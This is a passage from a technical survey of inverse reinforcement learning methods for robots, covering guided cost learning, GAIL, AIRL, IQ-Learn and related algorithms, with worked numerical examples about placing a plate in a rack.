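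In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) also sampled around a demonstration, but they estimated Z with a plain sum, without dividing by q. Finn and colleagues attribute the same omission to path integral IRL. In the plate example, suppose the sampler makes 80 gentle motions for every 15 fast ones, while the recordings contain nine gentle motions for each fast one. With the division, the program infers that the gentle motion's return is higher by ln 9, or 2.20. Without it, the inferred difference shrinks to 0.52, because the sampler's bias toward gentle motions already explains most of the recordings, and it would be zero if the sampler matched the demonstrator's proportions exactly. In a point-mass test with a known answer, Finn and colleagues found that leaving out the weights gave roughly the right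 average motion but far too much variation around it, as one would expect from a reward that is too flat.

Samples near the demonstrations also provide little information about mistakes the demonstrator never came close to making. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, retested a 2010 version of path integral IRL with 20 noisy copies of one demonstration. In a simple navigation task the learned cost did not avoid obstacles, and a simulated seven-joint arm stood mostly still. Their own method computes the best trajectory under the current cost and adds it to the samples. An early one ran straight into the obstacles, which gave the program an example of what to penalise, and 14 trajectories were enough. Righetti also worked on the 2013 method, so he is partly revising his own approach. However, the new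 solver needs a dynamics model, which sampling was meant to avoid.

### Guided cost learning

Guided cost learning, an algorithm by Finn and colleagues, also samples motions that score highly under the current reward, but it gets them by running the robot.

1. Start with a controller that moves at random or roughly tracks the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller a few times (five in their simulations) and add the trajectories to those from earlier rounds.
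3. Update the reward with gradient steps on L, using small batches of demonstrations and samples. Include each batch's demonstrations among its samples as well.
4. Improve the controller a little under the new reward while keeping its motions varied.
5. Return to step 2, and at the end keep both the reward and the controller.

In step 4, the program maximises expected return plus entropy, a measure of how varied the motions are. The controller that maximises this sum produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(return), which also makes it the ideal sampler. For the plate, every weight would then equal 410.8, and one draw would give Z exactly. Even a partly improved controller helps. If it draws the three motions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only about one in a thousand batches of ten draws misses the gentle motion, and the standard error of the estimate falls from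 about 556 to about 125. Without the entropy term, the controller in the point-mass test settled on a single motion.

Step 3 includes the demonstrations among the samples because L can otherwise fall without limit. In the batch with no gentle motion, adding x to both the reward for placing the plate and the penalty per contact raises the demonstrations' average return by 0.8x, leaves the idle motion's return unchanged and lowers the fast motion's by x. The program can therefore keep lowering L by increasing x. When the demonstrations also count towards Z, raising their returns raises the second term too. Finn and colleagues report that with small batches the objective often became unbounded when they left the demonstrations out.

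**Fused importance weights.** Runs on a real arm are expensive, so the program keeps trajectories from every earlier controller. To compute each trajectory's weight, it divides by the average of the trajectory's probabilities under all the controllers. If it divided by the probability under the trajectory's own controller, a good motion that a bad controller rarely produces could dominate the estimate. Suppose the idling robot and the improved controller contribute ten motions each, and the gentle motion has probability 0.05 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The average is 0.275, so every gentle motion gets a weight of 1,467, whereas one drawn by the idling robot would otherwise get 8,069. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017) derives that the estimate stays right on average if each sampler (here, each controller) counts in proportion to the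 number of samples it supplied.

Each demonstration also needs a probability, but nobody knows how likely the human was to produce it. Finn and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the recorded trajectories. This reduced accuracy only slightly in the point-mass test, but a single Gaussian would fit poorly if people approached the rack from the left in half the recordings and from the right in the rest.

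A neural network can fit 20 or 30 recordings in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties as regularisers. The smoothness penalty discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls, by squaring the change in slope between successive time steps. For example, costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 incur no penalty, while 10, 9, 3 and 2 incur 5² + 5² = 50. The progress penalty favours costs that fall steadily during a demonstration, on the assumption that the person is making progress towards a goal. The formula as printed penalises only rises of more than 1 per step, which is weaker than the description in the text. In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the smoothness penalty helped in all four settings and the progress penalty in three. Without the smoothness penalty, the arm never got the peg into the hole.

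Both penalties can affect safety. A hard contact is sudden, so its cost sequence might be 0, 0, 3, 0 and 0, which incurs a smoothness penalty of 54. The smoothness penalty therefore favors spreading out or shrinking the cost of contacts. The progress penalty suits placing a plate better than wiping a counter, because wiping has no single goal state.

Estimating L requires no dynamics model, but improving the controller in step 4 does. For each time step, the program fits a linear formula that predicts the next state from the current state and motor command, then uses these formulas to compute an improved controller. These formulas are accurate only near the motions just sampled, so the program limits how far the controller may change in one round. Guided cost learning is thus model-free only in the sense that no one gives it a model. In step 4, an engineer could instead use a policy optimiser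 that fits no model, but it would probably need more trial runs.

### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, directly controlling the torques in one seven-joint arm. People guided the arm by hand to record the demonstrations. The main text reports 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but the appendix lists 20 for the dish task and 30 for pouring.

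In the dish task, the robot had to place a plate it was already holding into a given slot of a rack. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the right slot. Finn and colleagues first wrote a cost function by hand, and the resulting motion was so fast and aggressive that it cracked a plate during learning. This is only one plate and one attempt at a cost function, but it shows how a cost function can look reasonable on paper and still cause damage during training.

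In the pouring task, the robot tried to pour 15 almonds into a cup that it could locate only through camera features, and it was scored on the percentage that landed in the cup. For both tasks, Finn and colleagues also froze the learned cost function and trained a new policy on it, a test discussed in a later section.

| Method | Dish placed | Almonds in the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy IRL | 0% | 10% |
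| Guided cost learning, policy learned alongside the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost | 100% | 34% |

The results table doesn't report the number of trials. The comparison is also more demanding than the original use of relative entropy IRL, because Finn and colleagues gave it the same neural network cost as their own method, whereas the original used a weighted sum of chosen features. A simpler cost without hidden layers scored 0 per cent on pouring with either method, so the task seemed to need the network. More samples would probably not have helped the older method. In the simulations, they generally made no difference to the earlier methods, because every sample came from the same unhelpful distribution.

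Guided cost learning used 90 sampled runs of five seconds each for the dish task, or seven and a half minutes of motion. In these runs, the robot practised on the same slot that Finn and colleagues then used to test it. That slot lay between the slots in the demonstrations.

The fall from 84.7 to 34 per cent matters most to anyone who wants to inspect or reuse the reward. The policy poured well because it was trained at the new cup position while the cost was still adapting. The finished cost did not contain enough information to train a policy to pour from scratch. Finn and colleagues conclude that on such tasks one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is sensible if the aim is to pour almonds, but it defeats the purpose of inferring a reward.

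### Signs that the estimate has failed

A few trajectories may carry nearly all the weight. A standard check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative as the batch. For one gentle, one fast and eight idle motions it is 1.01, so the ten runs provide about as much information as one. A higher effective sample size doesn't guarantee a better estimate. The formula includes only motions that were sampled, so the batch with two fast motions and no gentle one scores 2.0 even though its estimate of Z is much worse. The engineer should therefore also compare the demonstrations' returns with those of the best samples. If the demonstrations score far higher, the sampler has probably missed the trajectories that contribute most to Z.

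Another warning sign is a loss that keeps falling while the reward's parameters keep growing. The objective is then unbounded, as described above, and the learned reward depends on when training stopped. Bounding the weights prevents this growth, but the learned reward then depends partly on the bound. In the tests by Mehrdad and colleagues, the method of Aghasadeghi and Bretl needed such bounds on the simulated arm. Without them, it put so much weight on avoiding obstacles that the arm did not move.

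A cost that is valid only near the demonstrations is the hardest failure to notice, because the policy trained alongside it can look excellent. Testing the finished cost with a new cup position or a moved obstacle exposes the problem. Scoring deliberately bad motions, such as dropping the plate beside the rack, also exposes it if any of them gets a lower cost than a demonstration.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

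The weight for a whole trajectory is the product of one ratio per time step, so it becomes less reliable as motions get longer. If the model gives each action in a 100-step trajectory a probability only 10 per cent higher than the sampler does, the ratios multiply to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which a classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the robot's own trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented that version, it learned very poorly because using whole trajectories made the estimates too variable. They trained the classifier on single state-action pairs instead. Adversarial methods of this kind largely replaced guided cost learning, but *Recursive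 Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on the sampled estimate of Z.

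## Training a reward and a policy against each other

The classifier in adversarial IRL is a network that outputs D, the probability that a state-action pair came from a demonstration rather than the robot. The policy learns to produce pairs with a high D, which are harder to classify, so each network improves by training against the other. Generative adversarial networks learn to produce artificial images in the same way.

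Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GAIL. Its training loop runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Train the classifier to separate these pairs from the demonstrated ones.
3. Turn D into a reward. Versions differ in the formula, but log D − log(1 − D) is the easiest to follow. It is positive for pairs that resemble the demonstrations, negative for pairs that resemble the robot's own behaviour, and zero at D = 0.5.
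4. Improve the policy a little under this reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm, and return to step 1.

No step needs transition probabilities or the solution of a complete reinforcement learning problem. Every round does need new trial runs.

### Why GAIL leaves no reward behind

Ho and Ermon arrived at this loop by asking what IRL followed by reinforcement learning achieves. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. They proved that if the reward can be any function of state and action, and complicated rewards aren't penalised, a policy trained on the inferred reward has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Someone who wants only the policy doesn't need the reward, so GAIL skips inferring it and matches the occupancy measures directly. An exact match would forbid every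 state-action pair that happens to be missing from the recordings, so GAIL uses the classifier as a softer measure of the difference.

Suppose that near the rack the demonstrator moves slowly nine times in ten, while the untrained policy does so half the time. If both reach this state equally often, the best possible classifier gives D = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for the slow movement and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for the fast one. The rewards are 0.59 and −1.61, so the policy shifts towards moving slowly. Once it also moves slowly nine times in ten, D is 0.5 for both movements and both rewards are zero.

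Fu and colleagues point out that when training succeeds, the classifier outputs 0.5 for all states and actions. A second robot trained on the finished classifier would learn nothing about plates. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* therefore does not fully count GAIL as IRL.

GAIL is still a good way to get a policy from few demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that 200 state-action pairs from four demonstrations are enough for most of the standard simulated tasks. Those benchmarks make behavioural cloning look worse than it is, because they keep only every twentieth time step of each demonstration. With complete demonstrations, behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL.

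### How AIRL keeps the reward

Fu and colleagues' algorithm, AIRL, uses the same loop but gives the classifier a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

The program already knows π(a | s), the probability that its own policy takes action a in state s, so f is the only part it has to learn. Substituting D into the reward formula gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

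The first term, summed along a trajectory, is the return under f, and the average of the second is the policy's entropy. The policy therefore uses f as its reward function and maximises return plus entropy, as the controller in guided cost learning does.

When training succeeds, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now implies that exp(f) equals π, so f = log π. In the example, f is −0.11 for the slow movement and −2.30 for the fast one, so f retains the preference for the slow movement that GAIL's classifier loses.

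This reward has a weakness, though. It is the one that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when v is zero everywhere, and it only rewards the robot for doing what the demonstrator usually did. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks, g and h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave g free of it. To see what each part recovers, suppose that every action has one certain outcome and the true reward r depends only on the state. At the optimum, f is the *advantage* of the action, meaning its value Q(s, a) minus the value V(s) of the state. Since Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′), this gives

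f = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Comparing the two expressions suggests that g is the true reward and h is the value function. Fu and colleagues prove that this holds, up to constants, if the dynamics are decomposable.

The effect appears in the earlier example, where action a leads to X (reward 1) and b leads to Y (reward 2). With γ = 0.9, a noisily rational demonstrator (β = 1) chooses b 71 per cent of the time, so f is −1.24 for a and −0.34 for b. The difference of 0.9 must equal γ[h(Y) − h(X)], so h is 1 higher in Y than in X. The demonstrator has no choice to make in X or Y, so f is zero there and g equals h. Hence g is also 1 higher in Y, which matches the true difference in reward. A policy trained on g will therefore switch to a if someone swaps the effects of the two actions.

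If outcomes are random, for example when a plate sometimes slips, f is only a one-sample estimate of the advantage, and the derivation no longer applies exactly.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested whether these rewards still work when the dynamics change. They learned a reward in one simulated environment and then used it to train a new policy in another. When they changed the transition probabilities in the 16-state task mentioned earlier, a policy trained on the state-only reward performed as well as one trained on the true reward. With a reward that also depended on the action, the policy was only slightly better than random choice.

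In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to pass a wall on the left during the demonstrations and on the right during the test. No method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In the third test, the demonstrations came from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs.

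| Method on the disabled ant | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on a state-only reward from the adversarial version of guided cost learning | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that no demonstration contained. This is good evidence that the reward depended on forward motion rather than particular leg movements. GAIL's policy got no practice with the disabled legs, so the comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks. The gap between 130.3 and 315.5 matters more to an engineer who wants to reuse a reward, because both policies were trained from scratch on the same body.

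Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same between training and testing. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only one. This may be partly because the benchmark's true reward penalises motor effort, which a state-only reward cannot represent.

Later work has raised doubts about how often AIRL achieves the result guaranteed by its theorem. The theorem describes the outcome of perfect training, regardless of how the policy learns. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines which policy optimisers and environments allow AIRL to extract a disentangled reward, and proposes a hybrid of two optimisers. Replacing AIRL's optimiser with a faster one may therefore make the reward less reusable. The demonstrations in these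 tests came from policies trained on the true reward, so the tests provide little evidence about how AIRL performs on demonstrations recorded by people.

### Rewards that change how long the robot takes

Many adversarial methods use −log(1 − D) as the reward, which is never negative. Kostrikov and colleagues use an example with three states to show that this can make a robot delay finishing a task. The example is easy to adapt to the plate. The demonstrator brings the plate to the slot and pushes it in, while the policy brings it to the slot, pulls it back and brings it again before pushing it in.

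Half of the policy's moves are approaches, a quarter are retreats and a quarter are pushes, while the demonstrator's are half approaches and half pushes. The best classifier gives D = 1/2 for an approach, 2/3 for a push and 0 for a retreat, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the reward doesn't discourage the robot from pulling the plate back. This preference for longer episodes is called *survival bias*.

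Using log D instead creates the opposite problem. It is never positive, so the robot gains by ending the episode quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards which can take either sign avoid both biases. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that it can still favour ending the episode early. The time after an episode ends counts as zero by default. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the robot's behaviour, so most rewards are negative and zero is better than continuing. The robot could therefore learn to drop the plate or trigger an emergency stop if doing so ends the episode.

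Their remedy adds a state that follows the end of every episode and lets the program learn a reward for it. If the robot ends its episodes earlier than the demonstrator, this state makes up a larger share of the robot's data than of the demonstrations. The program then learns a negative reward for the state, which discourages the robot from ending early. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that the engineer has to modify the environment to include this state.

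The biases also make a method harder to evaluate. Kostrikov and colleagues report that a reward with a fixed sign sometimes produces good results without any demonstrations, because staying upright or finishing quickly is enough to solve the task. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the classifier learned anything. Training another policy on a constant reward of the same sign would show how much of the score comes from the bias.

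### Reusing old trial runs

GAIL can need up to 25 million practice steps on the standard simulated tasks, partly because it discards each policy's data when the policy changes. Kostrikov and colleagues also cut the number of steps by a factor of about ten on average, by keeping every trial run in a *replay buffer* and training both the classifier and the policy on it.

This means the classifier now compares the demonstrator with a mixture of all the robot's earlier policies. Importance weights could correct for this, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training worked well without them. An uncorrected buffer also preserves some reward after the policy has matched the demonstrator. If half the buffer's movements near the rack come from the untrained policy and half from the trained one, 70 per cent of them are slow. The rewards are then 0.25 for moving slowly and −1.10 for moving fast,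 instead of zero for both. These rewards depend on which mistakes the robot made during training, so a different run could leave a different reward.

### Limiting each change to the reward

Adversarial training can be unstable because each network's target moves whenever the other improves. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) address this in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* by limiting how far the reward may change in one round. They measure progress by the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions under the best policy for the current reward. Evaluating a new reward exactly would require finding its best policy, so they first approximate the log-likelihood with the old policy.

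The choice between slow and fast movements shows why the limit matters. Fix the reward for the fast movement at 0, and let x be the reward for the slow one. If the demonstrator moves slowly nine times in ten, the log-likelihood is 0.9x − ln(eˣ + 1). It rises from −0.69 at x = 0 to −0.33 at x = 2.2, then falls to −1.00 at x = 10. The approximation uses the policy for x = 0, which chooses each movement half the time, and equals 0.4x − 0.69. It has the right value and slope at x = 0 but keeps rising as x grows, so a program that followed it too far, say to x = 10, would end up with a worse reward than it started with.

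Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true log-likelihood from this approximation and the size of the change in reward. Choosing each update to raise the bound guarantees that the demonstrations never become less likely. The guarantee assumes that the program finds the exact best policy for each reward, which is impossible in practice for a robot arm. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, uses approximate policies and adaptive step sizes, so its stability is supported by experiments, not by the proof. They report that it matched or beat earlier methods on simulated locomotion and robotics tasks. Even if the guarantee held exactly, it would cover only how well the reward explains the demonstrations, and a shaped reward can explain them as well as the true one.

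### Rewards that describe the demonstrator instead of the task

A reward can separate demonstrations from other behaviour without indicating how to do the task in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose the demonstrations show plates going into slots 3 and 5. A reward that is high near those two paths and low everywhere else separates the demonstrations perfectly, but it doesn't help a robot that has to reach slot 8.

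*BC-IRL* reports that earlier IRL methods overfit in this way and proposes a different criterion. The program trains the policy under the current reward, checks how closely the policy matches the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward so that training on it would produce a closer match. In difficult tests of generalisation, this more than doubled the success rate of the earlier methods. The support for the method is experimental, since the criterion alone does not guarantee such an improvement. A reward for copying the demonstrator's usual action would also produce a matching policy.

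Mixing recordings from several people causes another kind of overfitting. Suppose one operator made 80 of the 100 recordings and always approaches the rack from the left out of habit. The classifier can use the left-hand approach as a sign of expertise, although the direction has nothing to do with placing plates well. A policy trained on the resulting reward may then approach from the left even where a tap is in the way.

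*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) keeps the recordings separate by source and penalises rewards that rely on features whose link to expert behaviour varies between sources. In the example, approaching from the left predicts expertise for only one operator, so the penalty discourages the reward from using it, but not from using gentle placement of the plate, which predicts expertise for every operator. In the paper's simulated experiments, policies trained on these rewards performed better under altered dynamics.

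The method assumes that all operators perform the same task nearly optimally and differ only in their preferences or circumstances. It cannot remove a habit they all share. Ovinnikov and colleagues also show that leaving the action out of the reward can introduce a misleading correlation between the source and the expert label. The state-only restriction therefore protects against changed dynamics but not against this problem, and recordings from several operators may need both the restriction and this method.

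### Style terms for walking robots

On walking robots, adversarial training often learns only a reward for the style of movement. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to distinguish recorded motion clips from the movements of a simulated character. The engineer writes a separate reward for the task, such as reaching a target, and adds the classifier's score as a reward for moving in the recorded style. Roboticists have since used these *adversarial motion priors* on legged robots, usually training the policy in simulation, where millions of steps are easy to run.

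The learned score here measures style and is not a reusable description of the task. It depends on the body and the policy that the classifier was comparing with the clips, and like GAIL's, it tends to become uninformative once the movements match. The hand-written task reward specifies the robot's goal, so someone assessing such a robot should examine that reward first.

### Learning a world model on the robot

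Few researchers have trained adversarial IRL entirely on real arms, because it needs so much practice. At ten actions a second, 25 million steps would take 29 days of continuous motion, and even a tenth as many would take about three days. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to pick up a block and place it past a line in less than 40 minutes, including resets and computation.

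MPAIL2 learns from camera images and the arm's own sensor readings, without the demonstrator's actions. It compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and learns a *world model* that predicts how those numbers change after each action. A reward network learns to score transitions in the demonstrations higher than those in the replay buffer. Before each action, the program simulates 512 seven-step plans in the world model, scores them with the learned reward and value functions, and refines the best ones.

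Han and colleagues tested the method on two real arms, with three training runs per task and 10 to 15 demonstrations. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Block push | Pick and place | Mug on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best saved version | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| MPAIL2, final version | 62% | 68% | 35% |
| Without planning, best saved version | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Without planning or world model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
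| Behavioural cloning, with recorded actions | 94% | 12% | 34% |

The comparison suggests that MPAIL2 succeeded because of its world model, since the version without one never succeeded in the same practice time. That version resembles Discriminator-Actor-Critic but is not the original algorithm, and it might have succeeded with more practice. Han and colleagues did not run their version of AIRL on the arms because it had almost never succeeded in simulation. The results for the best versions of MPAIL2 overstate its performance, because Han and colleagues selected those versions afterwards using success labels. An engineer without labels would have to use the final version, which did worse than behavioural cloning at pushing blocks and about the same at placing mugs.

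MPAIL2 learns a dynamics model, so it does not meet the definition used for model-free reward inference. Guided cost learning also fitted a dynamics model to its trial runs, and it needed seven and a half minutes of motion for the dish task. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but a learned dynamics model seems to be what reduces practice on real arms from days to minutes.

It is less clear whether the reward itself can be reused. When Han and colleagues continued training MPAIL2 on pushing blocks in the opposite direction, it reached its best result in 20 minutes instead of 50. Transferring only the image encoder and world model, with a new reward network, worked about as well as transferring everything. The time saved therefore came mostly from knowledge of how the arm and block move, not from the old reward.

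In a simulated experiment, Han and colleagues also showed that an action-based reward can become less informative as the policy improves. They compared how each reward and the true return ranked recent episodes. Late in training, the rank correlation with true return was 0.27 for a reward based on observed transitions and zero for one based on states and actions. By then the robot moved like the demonstrator, so its actions no longer distinguished successful episodes from failures, although the observed results still did.

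Shorter training means the robot spends less time following a partly learned reward, but it does not make that reward safe. Without a world model, the arm spent most of its training episodes moving repeatedly to the edges of its workspace. Han and colleagues relied on fixed position limits to keep the arm safe, not on anything the program had learned.

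## Inferring a reward without repeatedly solving for a policy

Adversarial methods alternate between changing the reward and improving a policy under it, and they use most of the robot's practice to improve the policy. Other methods learn a single function, the action value Q(s, a), and calculate both the policy and the reward from it.

### From Q to the reward

Suppose the demonstrator maximises return plus entropy, as the controller in guided cost learning does. The value V(s) of a state is then the average of Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) over the actions that the policy π chooses. The best policy takes each action with probability exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all actions. Under this policy, Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) is the same for every action, so

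V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging that statement gives the *inverse soft Bellman relation*:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V of the next state).

Computing a Q-function from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, whereas recovering the reward from the Q-function takes one subtraction. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) base a Bayesian method on this difference in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

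For example, suppose the arm holds the plate above the slot and can lower it slowly (Q = 3) or fast (Q = 1). Then V = log(e³ + e¹) = 3.13, and the demonstrator lowers it slowly 88 per cent of the time. After a slow movement the plate always stands, and that state is worth 2. After a fast one it stands half the time and slips half the time. A slipped plate is worth −2, so the average is 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are

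r(slow) = 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 and r(fast) = 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1.

The Q values differ by 2 but the rewards by only 0.2, because the demonstrator avoids the fast movement mainly for what follows it.

Since Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s), the relation is Cao and colleagues' formula in different notation, with a noise level of 1. The recordings therefore do not determine V(s), so the method needs another criterion to choose it.

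### IQ-Learn's single maximisation

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used the relation to remove the inner policy search. Maximum entropy IRL looks for the reward under which the demonstrator's return most exceeds the best return plus entropy that the robot could achieve, less a penalty on the reward. They replaced the reward in this problem with Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The best policy for a given Q is then known, so the program doesn't have to search for it. The robot's side also simplifies. Its reward plus entropy at each step averages V(s) − γV(s′), and adding these terms along a trajectory cancels everything except the value of the starting state, much as the potentials cancel in potential shaping. This leaves one function to maximise:

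J(Q) = E[φ(Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s′))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

The first average runs over the demonstrations and the second over starting states. A common choice is φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), where the squared term penalises large rewards and α sets how strongly. This penalty also determines the level V(s), which is otherwise free. Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q, so it has a single maximum if Q can be any function. This guarantee no longer holds when Q is a neural network, because J need not be concave in the network's parameters.

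When the robot chooses among a few discrete commands, the program can calculate V directly by summing over them. Motor torques are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral that the program cannot compute, and a second network has to approximate the policy. The program then alternates small updates to the two networks. It still trains the policy only once, but the usual version needs trial runs throughout training.

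Given one demonstration of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 and GAIL scored 233, compared with the expert's 5,313. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, IQ-Learn's rewards had a 0.99 correlation with the true rewards. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards depend on the dynamics, which makes them harder to reuse if the robot changes. For this reason, Chen and colleagues gave PIRO an explicit reward network.

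### When one outcome stands in for the average

The relation contains an expected value, but a recording shows only one next state for each action. IQ-Learn therefore calculates Q(s, a) − γV(s′) from the state that followed. Bajgar and colleagues note that this is exact only when each action has one certain outcome. In the example, this calculation gives the following rewards.

| Movement | Outcome | Value of next state | Reward from this outcome | Correct reward |
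|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Stands | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fast | Stands | 2 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Fast | Slips | −2 | 2.8 | 1 |

The slip gets the highest reward, because the formula subtracts the value of the next state and a slipped plate has a low value. The two rewards for the fast movement average 1, so they don't distort a policy trained under the same dynamics. On a better rack, where a plate moved fast ends up standing nine times in ten, the same two rewards average −0.44, so the program would discourage fast movements even though they are safer there.

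Squaring these rewards in the penalty creates a second error. The square of the correct reward for the fast movement is 1, but the squares of −0.8 and 2.8 average 4.24. The excess of 3.24 comes entirely from the difference in value between the two outcomes, so the program can reduce the penalty by assigning closer values to standing and slipped plates. More recordings of the same kind won't correct this.

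One remedy is to learn the average over outcomes first. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) does this by training a separate "shifted" Q-function, which estimates the discounted value of what follows each action, excluding the immediate reward. Training averages over many recorded outcomes, so it needs no transition model. The engineer can also use least squares to fit a reward network to the single-outcome rewards. The network learns their average because its only inputs are the state and action. This regression corrects the reported reward but not a Q-function that the penalty has already distorted.

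### Relatives that return a policy or a reward

**SQIL** fixes the reward in advance. It assigns 1 to every demonstrated transition and 0 to every transition from the robot's own runs, and runs ordinary soft Q-learning on both. Applying the inverse relation to the resulting Q mostly recovers those assigned rewards, so the useful output is the policy.

**ValueDICE** also expresses the reward through Q, and it can match the demonstrator's occupancy measure from recordings alone. It still trains the policy and Q against each other, and Garg and colleagues object that its gradient estimates are biased. An engineer can calculate a reward from its Q, although the method is designed to produce a policy.

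**LS-IQ** (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) addresses Q values that grow without limit during training. It penalises squared rewards on both the demonstrations and the robot's data, which turns IQ-Learn into a least-squares problem with fixed target rewards. With equal weights and a penalty constant of 1, the target rewards are +1 for demonstrations and −1 for the robot's data. If γ = 0.99, no Q value can then lie outside ±100, so LS-IQ clips its Q targets to that range. It also sets the Q target for demonstrated state-action pairs to the maximum of 100. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify this change by intuition and experiment, not proof.

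They also found that IQ-Learn assigns zero value to the time after an episode ends, which can create the survival and termination biases described earlier. LS-IQ instead calculates the value of a final state from the fixed rewards. In a small navigation task where entering a forbidden area ended the episode, the robot succeeded with this correction, while IQ-Learn succeeded inconsistently.

LS-IQ's stability does not make its reward reusable. Without an entropy bonus, the ideal reward is the difference between the demonstrator's and the robot's visit frequencies, divided by their sum. For the slow and fast movements in the GAIL example, the rewards start at 0.29 and −0.67. As with GAIL, both become zero when the robot matches the demonstrator. An entropy bonus prevents an exact match and preserves some preference between the movements, but the strength of that preference depends on the engineer's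 settings.

**Coherent soft imitation learning** first clones the demonstrator's actions. It then uses the log-probability of each action under the cloned policy, relative to a reference policy, as the reward for further training. The clone is already optimal for that reward, so further training starts from sensible behaviour. The method produces an explicit reward, but initially that reward adds no information beyond what the clone has already learned.

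**Successor feature matching** uses Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. A network predicts the current policy's discounted feature totals, and the differences between these and the demonstrator's totals are the weights in the next policy update. These weights shrink toward zero as training succeeds, so the method produces a policy but no reward function.

IQ-Learn is the most natural of these methods for learning a reward without a separate reward loop, provided the dynamics stay the same.

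### Starting practice where the demonstrator went

A second approach keeps the explicit reward and the policy search but makes the search take much less computation. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy and colleagues do this by starting the robot's practice from states in the demonstrations.

Suppose the arm has three commands at each of ten steps, and only one sequence places the plate. A robot that always starts from the beginning may have to try 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. If it starts one step before the end of a demonstration, it can find the right last command in three tries. It can then start two steps before the end, try three commands and finish with the one it already knows. Working backwards takes 30 tries. Real tasks have noise and more than one good sequence, but starting from points along a demonstration reduces the number of tries for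 the same reason. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the required practice as growing polynomially with the length of the task when the robot can be reset to such points.

The technique works with any IRL algorithm, so an engineer can combine it with a state-only reward and keep that reward afterwards. This is an advantage over the Q-based methods when the robot may change.

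The method mainly requires being able to put the robot in an arbitrary state, which most simulators allow. On a real arm, someone might place the plate halfway into the slot by hand, but it is much harder to reproduce a moving arm's joint speeds and a sliding plate's position. Swamy and colleagues say it is unclear how to meet this requirement in the real world.

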